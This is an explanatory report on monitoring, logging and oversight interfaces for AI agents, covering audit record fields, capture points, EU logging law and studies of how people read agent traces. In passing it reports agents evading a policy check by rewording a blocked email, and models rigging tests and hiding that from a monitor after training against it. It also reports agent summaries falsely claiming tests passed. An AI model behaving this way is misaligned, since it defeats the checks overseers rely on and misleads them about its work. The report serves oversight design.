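# Designing Monitoring and Oversight Interfaces for Autonomous AI Agents

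## What people need to see when an AI agent works on its own

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. A tool is software the model can call, such as a database search, a web browser, a command line or an email program. At each turn, the model receives the task and a history of what has happened so far, and outputs either a tool call or an answer. The surrounding software runs the call and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model finishes or something stops it. Agents can now work like this for hours, often many at a time, and few people read every step. People learn what an agent did from records of its steps and from the screens that display those records. Monitoring and oversight interfaces are those screens, together with the software that collects the records and controls who may open them.

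The word "agent" has no settled definition. The AI company Anthropic, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), counted a system as an agent if it had tools that let it act, for example by running code or messaging other agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, also required that the system plan for itself, and excluded programs that only complete a programmer's code. On either definition, the agent is more than its model. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write the whole system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness (the software that gives the model its tools, memory and permissions), E the environment in which it acts, and U the person or institution that delegates the task. M produces the text, but the agent's actions change E, and its authority to act comes from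 U. A screen that shows only the model's text therefore leaves out most of the system.

### The customer email

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary case in which a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on someone's behalf. The next day, the recipient complains that the email disclosed private information. A closer look shows that the agent had first tried to send a different email, but a policy check (a rule in the harness that inspects an action before it takes effect) had blocked it. For illustration, we will also assume that a customer-service employee gave the agent the task and that her manager approved the second email.

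| | Event | What the complaint puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee asks the agent to answer a customer | Did the request call for any private details? |
| 2 | The agent reads customer records | Whose records, and did the task need them all? |
| 3 | The agent queries an outside service | Did customer data leave the company in the query? |
| 4 | The agent drafts an email and tries to send it | What did the first draft contain? |
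| 5 | A policy check blocks the draft | Which rule, and which words set it off? |
| 6 | The agent rewrites the email | Did it take the private details out, or only reword them? |
| 7 | The manager approves the new version | What did the manager's screen show? |
| 8 | The agent sends the email | Is this the text the manager approved? |

Nian and colleagues ask what happened in such a case, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. The recipient has the email, so nobody disputes its wording. But people cannot tell from the wording whether the private details came from the customer records, the outside service or the employee's request.

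Whether the agent was allowed to send the email depends on events 4 to 7. A log of only events 2 and 8 would be accurate, but it wouldn't show whether the agent went straight from the records to the email or first encountered a rule and reworded the text until the rule no longer applied.

Responsibility is even harder to determine. The manager approved the email, but if her screen showed only the final text, she had no reason to look for private details in it. Somebody else wrote the policy check, and somebody gave the agent access to the records. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) repeats a warning from Fink, a writer on the European rules, that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

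### Runs, events, logs, traces and dashboards

Events 1 to 8 make up one run, which is a single execution of an agent on a task, from the request to the end. The same agent may answer hundreds of customers in a day, each in a separate run, and go wrong in only one of those runs.

An event is one recorded step of a run, such as a tool call, an approval or a file change. If a policy check refuses an action but the harness doesn't record the refusal, the log has no event for it, and a reader cannot tell that run from one in which the check refused nothing.

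A log is the stored sequence of events, though OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, the introduction to an open standard for recording what software does, uses the word for a single timestamped message, which need not belong to any particular request. Without that link, related entries are hard to match on a busy day. The log lists entries from several hundred runs in order of time, so the manager's approval may appear forty lines below the draft it refers to, among approvals of other people's emails.

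A trace is a record of the linked steps in one run. OpenTelemetry builds traces out of spans, each of which records one unit of work, including its times and other details. A root span covers the whole request, and the other spans are nested beneath it to show which work took place inside which. Many tools display them as a waterfall chart, with bars along a time axis. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets the standard names, such as "invoke_agent" for a call to an agent and "execute_tool" for a call to a tool. The customer email would be one "invoke_agent" span, with "execute_tool" spans beneath it for the records, the outside service and the sending. The list of standard operation names has no entry for a human approval or for a refusal by a policy check, so the company would have to add its own names for those.

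How much detail a log contains also depends on what writes it. Often the agent's own software does, and *AgentSpy* (2026) argues that such a log records nothing more detailed than individual actions. If the agent runs a script, the log shows that the script ran but may not show which files it read.

A dashboard is a screen that shows the state and history of one or more agents. It draws on logs and traces and often adds totals; *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists step counts, error rates, delays and the amount of text the model processes. The customer email would probably look like a success on a dashboard made up of such totals, because the agent finished, no tool returned an error, and the rewrite took a few seconds.

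### Watching, overseeing, steering and auditing

"We monitor our agents" can refer to four activities, and a company may do one thoroughly and the others hardly at all.

Watching, or monitoring in the strict sense, means collecting information about what an agent does. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define it as any measurement of a system in use, continuous or not. They sort it by what the watcher wants to know: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, whether people find it transparent and of good quality, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and whether it benefits people on a large scale. The complaint about the email is a matter of compliance, and a company could measure security and uptime around the clock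 without discovering it. Monitoring in this sense also doesn't require anyone to act, and a program can do it with no one present.

Oversight adds a person who is responsible for noticing what an agent does and acting on it. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, defines oversight as monitoring and intervening, typically while the system runs, to reduce risk sufficiently. According to one of the seminar's talks, an overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant knowledge, and intentions that fit the role. The manager had power over the email, since she could refuse it, and there is no reason to doubt her intentions. Whether she had the relevant knowledge depends on what her screen showed her, which is the part an interface designer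 controls.

Steering means changing what the agent does, by correcting its instructions, taking away a permission, refusing an action or stopping the run. Many definitions of oversight include steering, as Langer and colleagues' does, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats real-time monitoring and the power to override as parts of one thing. When designing an interface, it is useful to distinguish monitoring from steering, because a company can buy one without getting the other. Tools that capture logs and traces collect data for later inspection, as *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) points out, and do not themselves influence the run. Only the policy check, which is software, and the manager influenced the email run while it was in progress.

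Steering an agent, unlike watching it, depends on timing. Anthropic contrasts two ways of supervising its coding agent: approving each action before it happens, or letting the agent work while standing ready to interrupt. Interrupting suits work that someone can undo. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action, and a stop button is useless a second after event 8. *Regulating AI Agents* raises the same doubt about rollbacks, which return a system to an earlier state but cannot retract an email that has been delivered. *AI Agents Under EU Law* interprets Article 14 of the European AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, to mean that reviewing an irreversible action afterwards is not enough if the action would leave an unacceptable risk. On that reading, the system needs some means of intervening in real time, such as a confirmation step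 before the action.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that constantly asking people for approval produces habit, fatigue and superficial consent. They would concentrate human attention before steps that have serious consequences, are hard to reverse or affect people other than the user. Sending the email meets that test, but reading a record may not. A cautious company might disagree, since a query to an outside service can disclose the record. People can also steer the agent before the run starts by setting limits or working out a plan with it, and Dhanorkar and colleagues count both as oversight work.

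Auditing usually begins after the run ends. Nian and colleagues define it as using the available evidence to reconstruct what the system did, check that against policy and assign responsibility. They distinguish it from auditability, which is whether the system produces, keeps and exposes enough trustworthy evidence, and from accountability, which is the goal. An auditor cannot retrieve a detail that nobody recorded, so the design of the log limits what an audit can cover. An audit trail therefore needs more careful design than an ordinary log, because it must be complete and protected enough for someone else to judge the run by it.

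Even a perfect record does not make a company answerable. Shi and DiFranzo treat a log as evidence within a procedure, and the procedure needs someone entitled to question the company, judge its conduct and require a correction. Langer and colleagues count auditors as overseers, though not at run time. That usage is reasonable, but it can hide that an auditor arrives too late to stop an agent from sending an email.

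### Who is looking

The user who gave the task wants to know whether the agent did it, which of its actions had consequences, and what can still be changed. A few lines would be enough to tell the employee that the agent answered the customer, that a rule blocked its first draft, and that the manager approved another. She also needs to be able to open the events behind those lines, because the agent may have written the summary itself. Shi and DiFranzo point to the risk in letting a system supply its own justification.

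The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and usually holds its logs. Someone in charge of two hundred agents cannot read every trace, and mostly needs to know which agent requires attention now. The seminar of Langer and colleagues considered the similar job of remotely supervising a fleet of driverless vehicles. A vehicle calls the supervisor when it meets a critical situation, so the supervisor does not watch continuously. Before taking over, the supervisor needs to know what kind of vehicle it is, where it is, why it called and what the options are. For the email, the equivalent would be the agent's name, the customer, the rule that blocked the draft, and a choice between approving, editing and refusing.

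A developer looking for faults wants to see far more: every step, every error, and the state of the environment at each point. With the email, the developer wants to know why the second draft got through, and can find out by viewing the two drafts side by side with the rule. This view also contains the most private information.

Outside auditors need to know where each piece of evidence came from, what permissions the agent had, who made each decision, and which version of the policy applied. If a company tightened its email rule after a complaint, auditors need the old rule to judge whether the agent broke it. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) identifies the auditor's main question as whether one can reconstruct what a system did without privileged access from its vendor. A company is harder to check when auditors have to ask it to run each search.

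The people affected by an agent's action are the easiest to forget, because they have no account on the system and may never have agreed to anything. *AI Agents Under EU Law* gives the example of someone who receives an agent's email and may not know that an AI system is involved. Zhu and Cai therefore keep affected people separate from U and argue that they need their own channels for being notified, contesting what happened and getting a remedy. According to Shi and DiFranzo, an affected person needs to see the action that involved them, the authority the agent claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a route to correction. If the private details in the email belonged to another customer, that customer is also affected and does not know the email exists. Neither the recipient nor that customer should receive the full trace, since it may contain other people's records.

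One person can hold several of these roles. A programmer who runs a coding agent on her own laptop is user, operator and developer. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) cautions against tying needs too strictly to roles, because people in different positions often want the same thing: to judge whether a system's output is accurate and how far to trust it. Still, no single screen suits everyone, because a full trace exposes too much and a summary may omit the event someone needs to dispute a decision. Shi and DiFranzo propose a separate view for each role, all tied to the same action identifier and source record.

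Several design choices follow from the email. The log has to include refusals, retries and approvals as well as completed actions. Every view of a run should link to the same events, so that people who disagree about the email can refer to the same record. Anyone approving an irreversible action should first see what the agent has already tried. Permission to view a run should not include permission to steer it. Before anyone complains, the company has to decide who may see which records, where to keep them, how to show that nobody has altered them, and what it can give an outsider without disclosing the private information again.

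## What the log must contain

A log is sufficient if someone who was not there can settle a dispute about a run from the log alone. The company has to guess in advance which disputes will come up. For the customer email, they concern what the agent sent, what it had tried before, which rules applied, and who requested and approved the email. Nian and colleagues turn such questions into requirements for a record. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) propose a concrete format in *Agent Flight Recorder*, which is the easier place to start.

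### Eight fields for every action

The Agent Flight Recorder is a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls and logs each one as an event with eight fields. The table shows these fields, with made-up details, for both attempts to send the customer email.

| Field | What it holds | First attempt (blocked) | Second attempt (sent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed | Send email: recipient, first draft | Send email: recipient, second draft |
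| Policy evaluation | Which checks ran, their verdicts (allow, deny or escalate), and the policy version | Personal-data rule, version 7: deny | Personal-data rule, version 7: escalate to a person |
| Human approval | Whether a person authorised the action, who, when, and what the approval prompt showed | None sought | The manager, 14:32, with the text on her screen |
| Execution | The exact call that ran | Nothing ran | The call to the mail server, with the full text |
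| Effects | What changed: a result, a response or an error | A refusal, returned to the agent | The mail server accepted the message |
| Context provenance | The sources and earlier tool outputs the agent used, and the environment it ran in | Customer records, the outside service's reply; live system | The same, plus the refusal |
| Code provenance | Fingerprints of the agent's version, its tools' code and its add-ons | Agent release 3.1, email tool | The same |
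| Delegation provenance | The agent that requested the action, the matching event in that agent's log, and the authority it passed on | No other agent involved | No other agent involved |

The "intent" field holds the action the model proposed, not its motive. It is separate from the execution field because software between the model and the tool may change the call. If the email tool adds a second recipient, the two fields will differ. An auditor can also compare the approval and execution fields to check whether the manager approved the text that went out. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approval carry a cryptographic signature tied to that one action, because anyone can type a name into a field.

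The context field identifies each source by a hash, a short string computed from the source's content. An auditor can use the hash to confirm which version of a customer's record the agent read, provided somebody kept that version.

The last row shows a gap in the format. None of the eight fields, as Bindschaedler and colleagues define them, identifies the human who gave the task, so the run's record omits the employee who started it. They designed the delegation field for agents that pass work to other agents. A company could easily add the employee to the record if it noticed the omission.

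Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in artificial logs, then compared plain-text searches with queries on structured fields. A text search for the policy check that mattered returned 79 matches, and one for the delegated action returned 13. Only one match in each search was right. The structured queries returned only the right events. The advantage is probably smaller in a real investigation, because the researchers wrote both the failures and the queries, and they compared their format with plain logging rather than a mature audit product. The extra structure takes little storage, increasing the average event from 272 to 476 bytes.

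### Four conditions for judging a run

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor has to reach, which covers the action, its context, whether it complied with policy, and who was responsible. Each part depends on a property of the record, and most of these properties can be measured. A fifth condition, protection against later changes, belongs with audit trails. The log that records only events 2 and 8 (reading the customer records and sending the email) is a useful test case.

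*Action recoverability* is how well an auditor can reconstruct what happened from the log. Nian and colleagues measure it by coverage and fidelity. Coverage is the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. Fidelity is the share of necessary fields that survive for each recorded action, averaged over those actions. If we count the reading of records, the outside query, the first attempt, the approval and the sending as relevant, the two-event log covers 2 of 5 actions, or 40%. If its entry for the email gives only the tool and the time, and an auditor also needs the recipient and the text, that entry's fidelity is 50%. A log that records only that each call took place can have full coverage but almost no fidelity.

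*Lifecycle coverage* measures context as the share of a run's phases that appear in the log. A phase is a stretch of consecutive steps of the same kind. The email run has six: the request, the gathering of information, the blocked attempt, the rewriting, the approval and the sending. The two-event log shows two of them, so its coverage is one third. Nian and colleagues add a second number, the gap burden, which measures the amount of activity in the missing phases. Here it is five steps. The gap burden matters because a log with 90% coverage could be missing one step or a thousand.

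An auditor cannot tell from either number whether a missing phase was never recorded or never happened. Nian and colleagues consider this an open problem and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. Single fields need the same treatment, because "None sought" in the approval field is evidence that nobody asked for approval, while a blank may mean only that the field was never filled in.

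*Responsibility attribution* means tracing an action from whatever carried it out back to whoever started it. For the email, that chain runs from the email tool to the agent to the employee. The measure is the share of relevant actions for which the log records the whole chain. Chains get longer when agents delegate. In an example from Nian and colleagues, agent A gives a task to agent B, which picks a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. A log that shows only B's call omits agent A and anyone before it in the chain. Even a complete chain identifies causes without settling who is to blame. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) distinguishes tracing a technical failure from allocating legal or organisational responsibility. The manager's approval could count heavily in allocating responsibility while explaining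 little of the technical failure.

*Policy checkability*, the remaining condition, asks whether the record contains enough to decide if the agent complied.

### What one missing field does

Nian and colleagues restrict this condition to structural rules, which a program can check against a record, such as "this tool requires prior approval". The check can find that the run complied with the rule, that it violated the rule, or that the record is not enough to decide. Their proposition is that a rule is undecidable if any field it requires is absent from the record of every step that could supply the required fields.

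The proof is one line long: deciding the rule requires every field in F to appear in what the log recorded about S, and one of them doesn't. Nian and colleagues admit that the result is not deep. It matters in practice because it holds however many events are logged, so a company can log ten million emails and still be unable to say whether anyone approved them.

Suppose the company has five rules:

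- A manager must approve every email to a customer.
- The approval must come before the email goes out.
- The text sent must match the text the manager saw.
- The person who approves an email must not be the person who gave the task.
- No email may go out if the personal-data rule denied it.

With all eight fields, an auditor can decide four of these five rules. The fourth rule is undecidable because the format has no field for the employee's name. Removing the approval field makes the first three undecidable too. Only the last can still be decided, because it depends on the policy and execution fields. The share of decidable rules falls from 80% to 20%, although the log contains the same number of events.

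The proposition is a little too strong if we read "requires" loosely. It holds for fields that every possible verdict depends on, but a reviewer can sometimes establish a violation without a missing field. For example, a rule might require both a passed check and a manager's approval before an agent sends an email. If the log shows that the agent sent the email after the check failed, the agent broke the rule, whether or not the manager approved. The reviewer would need the approval field only if the check had passed, to confirm that the agent complied.

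Even a complete record has limits. The recipient complained that the email disclosed private information, and "do not disclose private information" is a rule about meaning, a kind that Nian and colleagues leave to future research. The log can show the exact text and its sources, but a person still has to judge whether the email broke the rule.

Many real logs never had an approval field. Shah and Kathrotia describe an earlier study that replayed existing agent logs through a rule-checking program. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, and nobody can restore this missing information afterwards. General rules caught most of the attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the program had no record that somebody had authorised the risky step.

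### Where to capture events

A company can record events inside the agent's own software, at a gateway in front of its tools, or in the operating system of the computer the agent runs on (the host).

The agent's software, or harness, has access to the most information about what the model was working with. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness, not the model, to write the record, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. They also argue that lists of tool calls miss failures that occur when the harness moves information. Long runs produce more text than a model can process at once, so the harness replaces older history with a summary, a step called compaction. In one set of tests they cite, compaction preserved an average of only 17% of users' constraints. If the employee had written "don't mention other customers" and a summary dropped the line, a list of tool calls would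 look the same as if she had never written it. A harness can record which constraints were in the history before compaction and which remained in the summary.

Shah and Kathrotia built such a recorder and tested it on 240 runs, half of them with planted faults. The faults included dropped constraints, reused approvals and instructions hidden in material the agent read.

| What the log held | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
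|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Spans in OpenTelemetry's style | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Shah and Kathrotia's full record | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The last row favors the design because Shah and Kathrotia chose the six families of fault to match the places where their software records something. The experiment shows that a tool-call log misses most of these faults, but it doesn't show how often they occur in practice. Removing parts of the record gave a more informative result. Without the fields that link each piece of text to its origin, the share of faulty runs traced to the right step fell to 48.3%, the largest drop from any removal. For the email, those links would connect a sentence in the draft to the customer record it came from.

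The harness can record little of what happens inside a tool, such as which files a script opens. It also records only what developers instrument, so if a developer forgets to log the retry path, retries will be missing from the log.

A gateway is a checkpoint that every tool call must pass through. Nian and colleagues describe one called Aegis, which some of them built. It reads the arguments of each call before the tool runs, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. The same program makes the decision and writes the event, so it logs refusals as reliably as successes. In the email run, a gateway would record both drafts, the refusal and the approval. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is small compared with the seconds a model takes to respond.

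A gateway records only the calls that pass through it. If the agent writes a script that contacts the outside service directly, the gateway may record only the call to run the script, not the query. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own recorder, and add that nobody can detect an omitted event from the log alone. They suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove to an outsider which code it is running, but they have not built this. A gateway also captures little of what happened before a call reached it. Aegis, for example, records which agent made the call and in which session, but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

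The operating system can record much of what the other two miss, because it handles every file a program opens, every program that starts and every network connection, whether or not the agent's developers thought to log them. It could show that the script contacted an outside server at 14:29. But it can't identify tasks, rules or approvals, or read the contents of an encrypted connection, so it would record the sending of the email only as some data going to a mail server. It also couldn't show anything the outside service did with the customer's data, because that would have happened on another company's computer.

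Logging an agent that can run its own code therefore requires more than one capture point. The gateway should supply the main record, because proposals, refusals and approvals all pass through it, and the harness should add what the model was shown. The operating system's log provides a check on both. For example, only that log could reveal a network connection with no matching tool call, which would be a reason to investigate.

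### What OpenTelemetry records by default

Most companies will start from existing tracing software. OpenTelemetry's conventions are the closest to a common format, but they are unfinished. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* have the status "Development", and as of August 2026 the infrastructure company TrueFoundry was advising engineers to adopt the conventions but track versions, since names can still change. The conventions now cover creating and calling an agent, planning, running a tool, and connecting through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of linking models to tools.

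The default settings matter more than the vocabulary. OpenTelemetry's conventions make capturing message content optional, and the database company Greptime (2026) notes that developers must explicitly turn on recording for prompts and responses. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also mark the list of tools available to the agent as opt-in. These defaults are reasonable because prompts contain personal data and can be very long.

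But a company that keeps the software's default settings will get a trace of the customer email that contains neither draft. The trace will show that the agent ran, which model it called, how much text it processed and how long each step took. That is enough to investigate why an agent is slow, but it doesn't help with a complaint about what an email said.

The log should not record everything, because that would copy every customer's details into a second system. Shah and Kathrotia propose a log that holds identifiers, labels and hashes, with pointers to the full text in a separate store that is encrypted or has its own access controls. An engineer can then examine timings without opening anybody's email, and an auditor with permission can follow the pointers to the text. Their records averaged 524 bytes, so a thousand-record run takes about half a megabyte, excluding the stored text. Agents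 that work from screenshots need far more space, because the images have to be saved in case the page changes and can't be fetched again as the agent saw it.

### Whether to log the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave this text out of the log. They argue that its form varies between providers and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid logging it. These practical objections are serious, and the contract alone may decide the question for some companies, but none of them is about whether the text is true.

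One reason to keep the agent's reasoning is that it may reveal a purpose that isn't clear from its actions. In event 6, the agent rewrote an email that a rule had blocked. If its reasoning was "the rule looks for account numbers, so I'll spell the number out", the log would show that the agent was evading the rule. Without the reasoning, a reader might still infer this from the two drafts. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for watching reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave, but warn that the opportunity to do so is fragile.

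In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one model to watch another for cheating on programming tasks, for example by rigging the tests. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. When the researchers trained the watched model too strongly against the monitor, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

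Other results are less encouraging. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so current models may have different rates. The two experiments are compatible because rigging a set of tests takes planning, which a model may need to do in writing, while using a hint takes almost no work.

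An auditor should therefore treat reasoning as a lead, and no rule should depend on it for a verdict. If the text describes evading the rule, the auditor has a strong reason to investigate. A description of removing the private details proves very little, but the auditor can check the second draft itself. Where contracts and privacy law allow, it makes sense to store reasoning separately from the record of actions, in a field with tighter access. That field should be labeled as either the model's full text or a summary, since some providers supply only a summary.

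Researchers can also measure a model's internal activity, for instance by training a small classifier to recognise patterns associated with deception. In principle, this could reveal what the written reasoning omits. None of the record formats described here has a place for these measurements, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude model internals from theirs.

### What European law requires

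The European AI Act requires logging and oversight for "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as biometric identification and hiring. Annex I covers AI in products that other European safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. An agent that answers customers' emails would probably fall into neither group, but if it were also asked to rank job applicants, it would almost certainly fall under Annex III.

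These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Many web pages still give the old date of 2 August 2026, including the Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 19. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

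The four most relevant articles distinguish the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it and roughly corresponds to the operator.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result, which amounts to an approval field. The law doesn't specify fields for other high-risk systems, so a provider could build a log that records many events but not who approved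 what.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A log helps overseers notice anomalies and interpret output, but a logging tool alone meets only part of the article's requirements.

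Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

The European Commission's **Article 26** places the same minimum on deployers for the logs they control. It also requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the law defines, and report serious incidents immediately. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

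The phrase "under their control" could cause problems when applied to agents, because one run may pass through a model provider, a tracing service and several outside tools, each with part of the record. A company that wants the whole trace should arrange access to the parts others hold by contract before it needs them.

Six months can also be too short, because some agents keep a memory between runs. A note written in January may influence an email in September, and if the company deleted January's log in July, nobody can find out where the note came from. Shah and Kathrotia would keep the history behind a memory for as long as the memory itself exists, which could mean years for a long-lived agent.

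## How a person reads an agent's trace

A log can contain every necessary field and still be nearly impossible to read. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) reports that the raw traces from 3,973 coding-agent runs averaged 35,664 lines each. Interfaces therefore rearrange a trace so that people can read it, but every arrangement makes some mistakes easier to spot and others easier to miss.

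*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, run at Microsoft Research, on how people check an agent's work. In one task, a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, plans to visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year, and the agent has to work out how much they would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. The arithmetic is easy, but the prices are hard to work out because the aquarium charges different amounts on different days and has separate prices for Washington residents. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one.

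### Six ways to show one run

The table shows how six common displays would present a run in which the agent guessed the youth price.

| Display | What the reader sees | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step feed | Every search, click and calculation in order, with screenshots | The one line where the agent estimates the youth price |
| Summary | The saving, with a sentence or two on how the agent got there | The estimate, unless the agent mentioned it |
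| Timeline | How long the agent spent on each page and on the calculation | The estimate, because a guess looks the same as a lookup |
| Flowchart | Find ticket prices, find pass prices, multiply by four, subtract | That one ticket price did not come from any page |
| Answer with cited evidence | The saving, with links from the prices to screenshots | A price with no link, or a link to the wrong day's price |
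| Checklist | Requirements (two adults, two children, four visits) with ticks, and assumptions such as "not Washington residents" | The order of the steps, and any assumption missing from the list |

A person reading a trace usually starts with the feed of the agent's actions. Microsoft's Magentic-UI lists the agent's plan, puts each action under the step it belongs to, summarizes each group of actions and shows screenshots beside the text. If the agent made a guess, it would be somewhere in this feed, but nine of the 12 people who tried the interface complained that the material was verbose, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps.

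An agent's closing summary is quicker to read than its log, but it leaves out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' closing summaries with their logs across more than 5,000 real sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, but it is more worrying that summaries were about equally sparse whether or not the developer later had to correct the agent's code. A reader therefore can't treat a sparse summary as a warning sign.

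Some claims in the agents' final messages were not supported by what the agents had done. One agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it searched the test files but never ran a test. When agents departed from their plans, their final messages also tended to resemble the plan more than the work. In interviews for *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026), 12 experienced users of coding agents questioned the reliability of agent-written summaries and preferred displays built from actions they could check.

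Timelines and flowcharts show the whole run by leaving out the content of each step. A timeline is good for finding out why a run took three hours, while flowcharts and trees are better for showing its structure. Jyu and colleagues draw each repeated action as a single node, which reduces the average run to about 35 nodes and makes it obvious when an agent is stuck in a loop. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a tree to show which directions a research agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. The plain log in the study contained the same information, but participants often failed to find it.

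The last two displays, cited evidence and the checklist, start from the answer. With cited evidence, the reader clicks on a phrase to see the screenshot it came from. The checklist separates requirements, which people can write down before the run, from assumptions, the choices the agent made during the run that affect the answer. Of the six displays, only the checklist has an obvious place for the aquarium's resident prices.

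### How often people caught the mistakes

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues began with the existing feed, giving 12 employees of a large technology company three tasks to run at the same time and letting them correct the agent at any time. Among the attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts at ordering a pizza, 5 of 10 at collecting tuna recipes and 10 of 12 at answering the aquarium question.

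The mistakes were small. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the cart but the browser showed two, and the participant believed the log. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent hadn't scrolled down to a section whose heading was already on the screen. In the aquarium task, the agent guessed the youth price for six participants. Only three of them noticed, and none of those three ended up with the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington, and one of them happened to be watching at the right moment.

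The researchers then asked 12 people, eight of them from the earlier group, to judge finished runs using a flowchart, an answer with citations or a checklist. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with citations and 65% with the checklist. On wrong answers, they spent an average of about nine minutes with the checklist, seven with the flowchart and five with citations.

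The ranking is plausible, but this study can't establish it. The percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23, so three verdicts separate each display from the next. Each display also had its own tasks, so the errors shown with the checklist may have been easier to spot. The scoring was uneven too. Participants could answer "insufficient information", which the researchers accepted as correct for both of the wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays.

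For a fairer test, the researchers built a checklist into the feed and compared it with the feed alone. Readers could click a requirement or assumption to jump to the matching text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had not found the information, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 7.

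| Measure | Feed alone | Feed with checklist | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence after catching the error | 3.5 | 4.2 | 0.37 (−0.41 to 1.23) |
| Confidence after missing the error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

With the checklist, people caught errors 41 seconds faster on average, and individual times varied by about 62 seconds. This gives an effect size of roughly 0.65, measured as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

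The intervals matter more than the labels because they give the range of true effects that would fit the data reasonably well. With 12 participants, that range is very wide. The checklist could have made people's verdicts moderately worse or much better. The interval for time includes zero, so the speed-up may be due to chance. Only the interval for the rise in confidence among people who missed the error excludes zero, and only barely. The researchers compared many subgroups, so one such result isn't strong evidence on its own.

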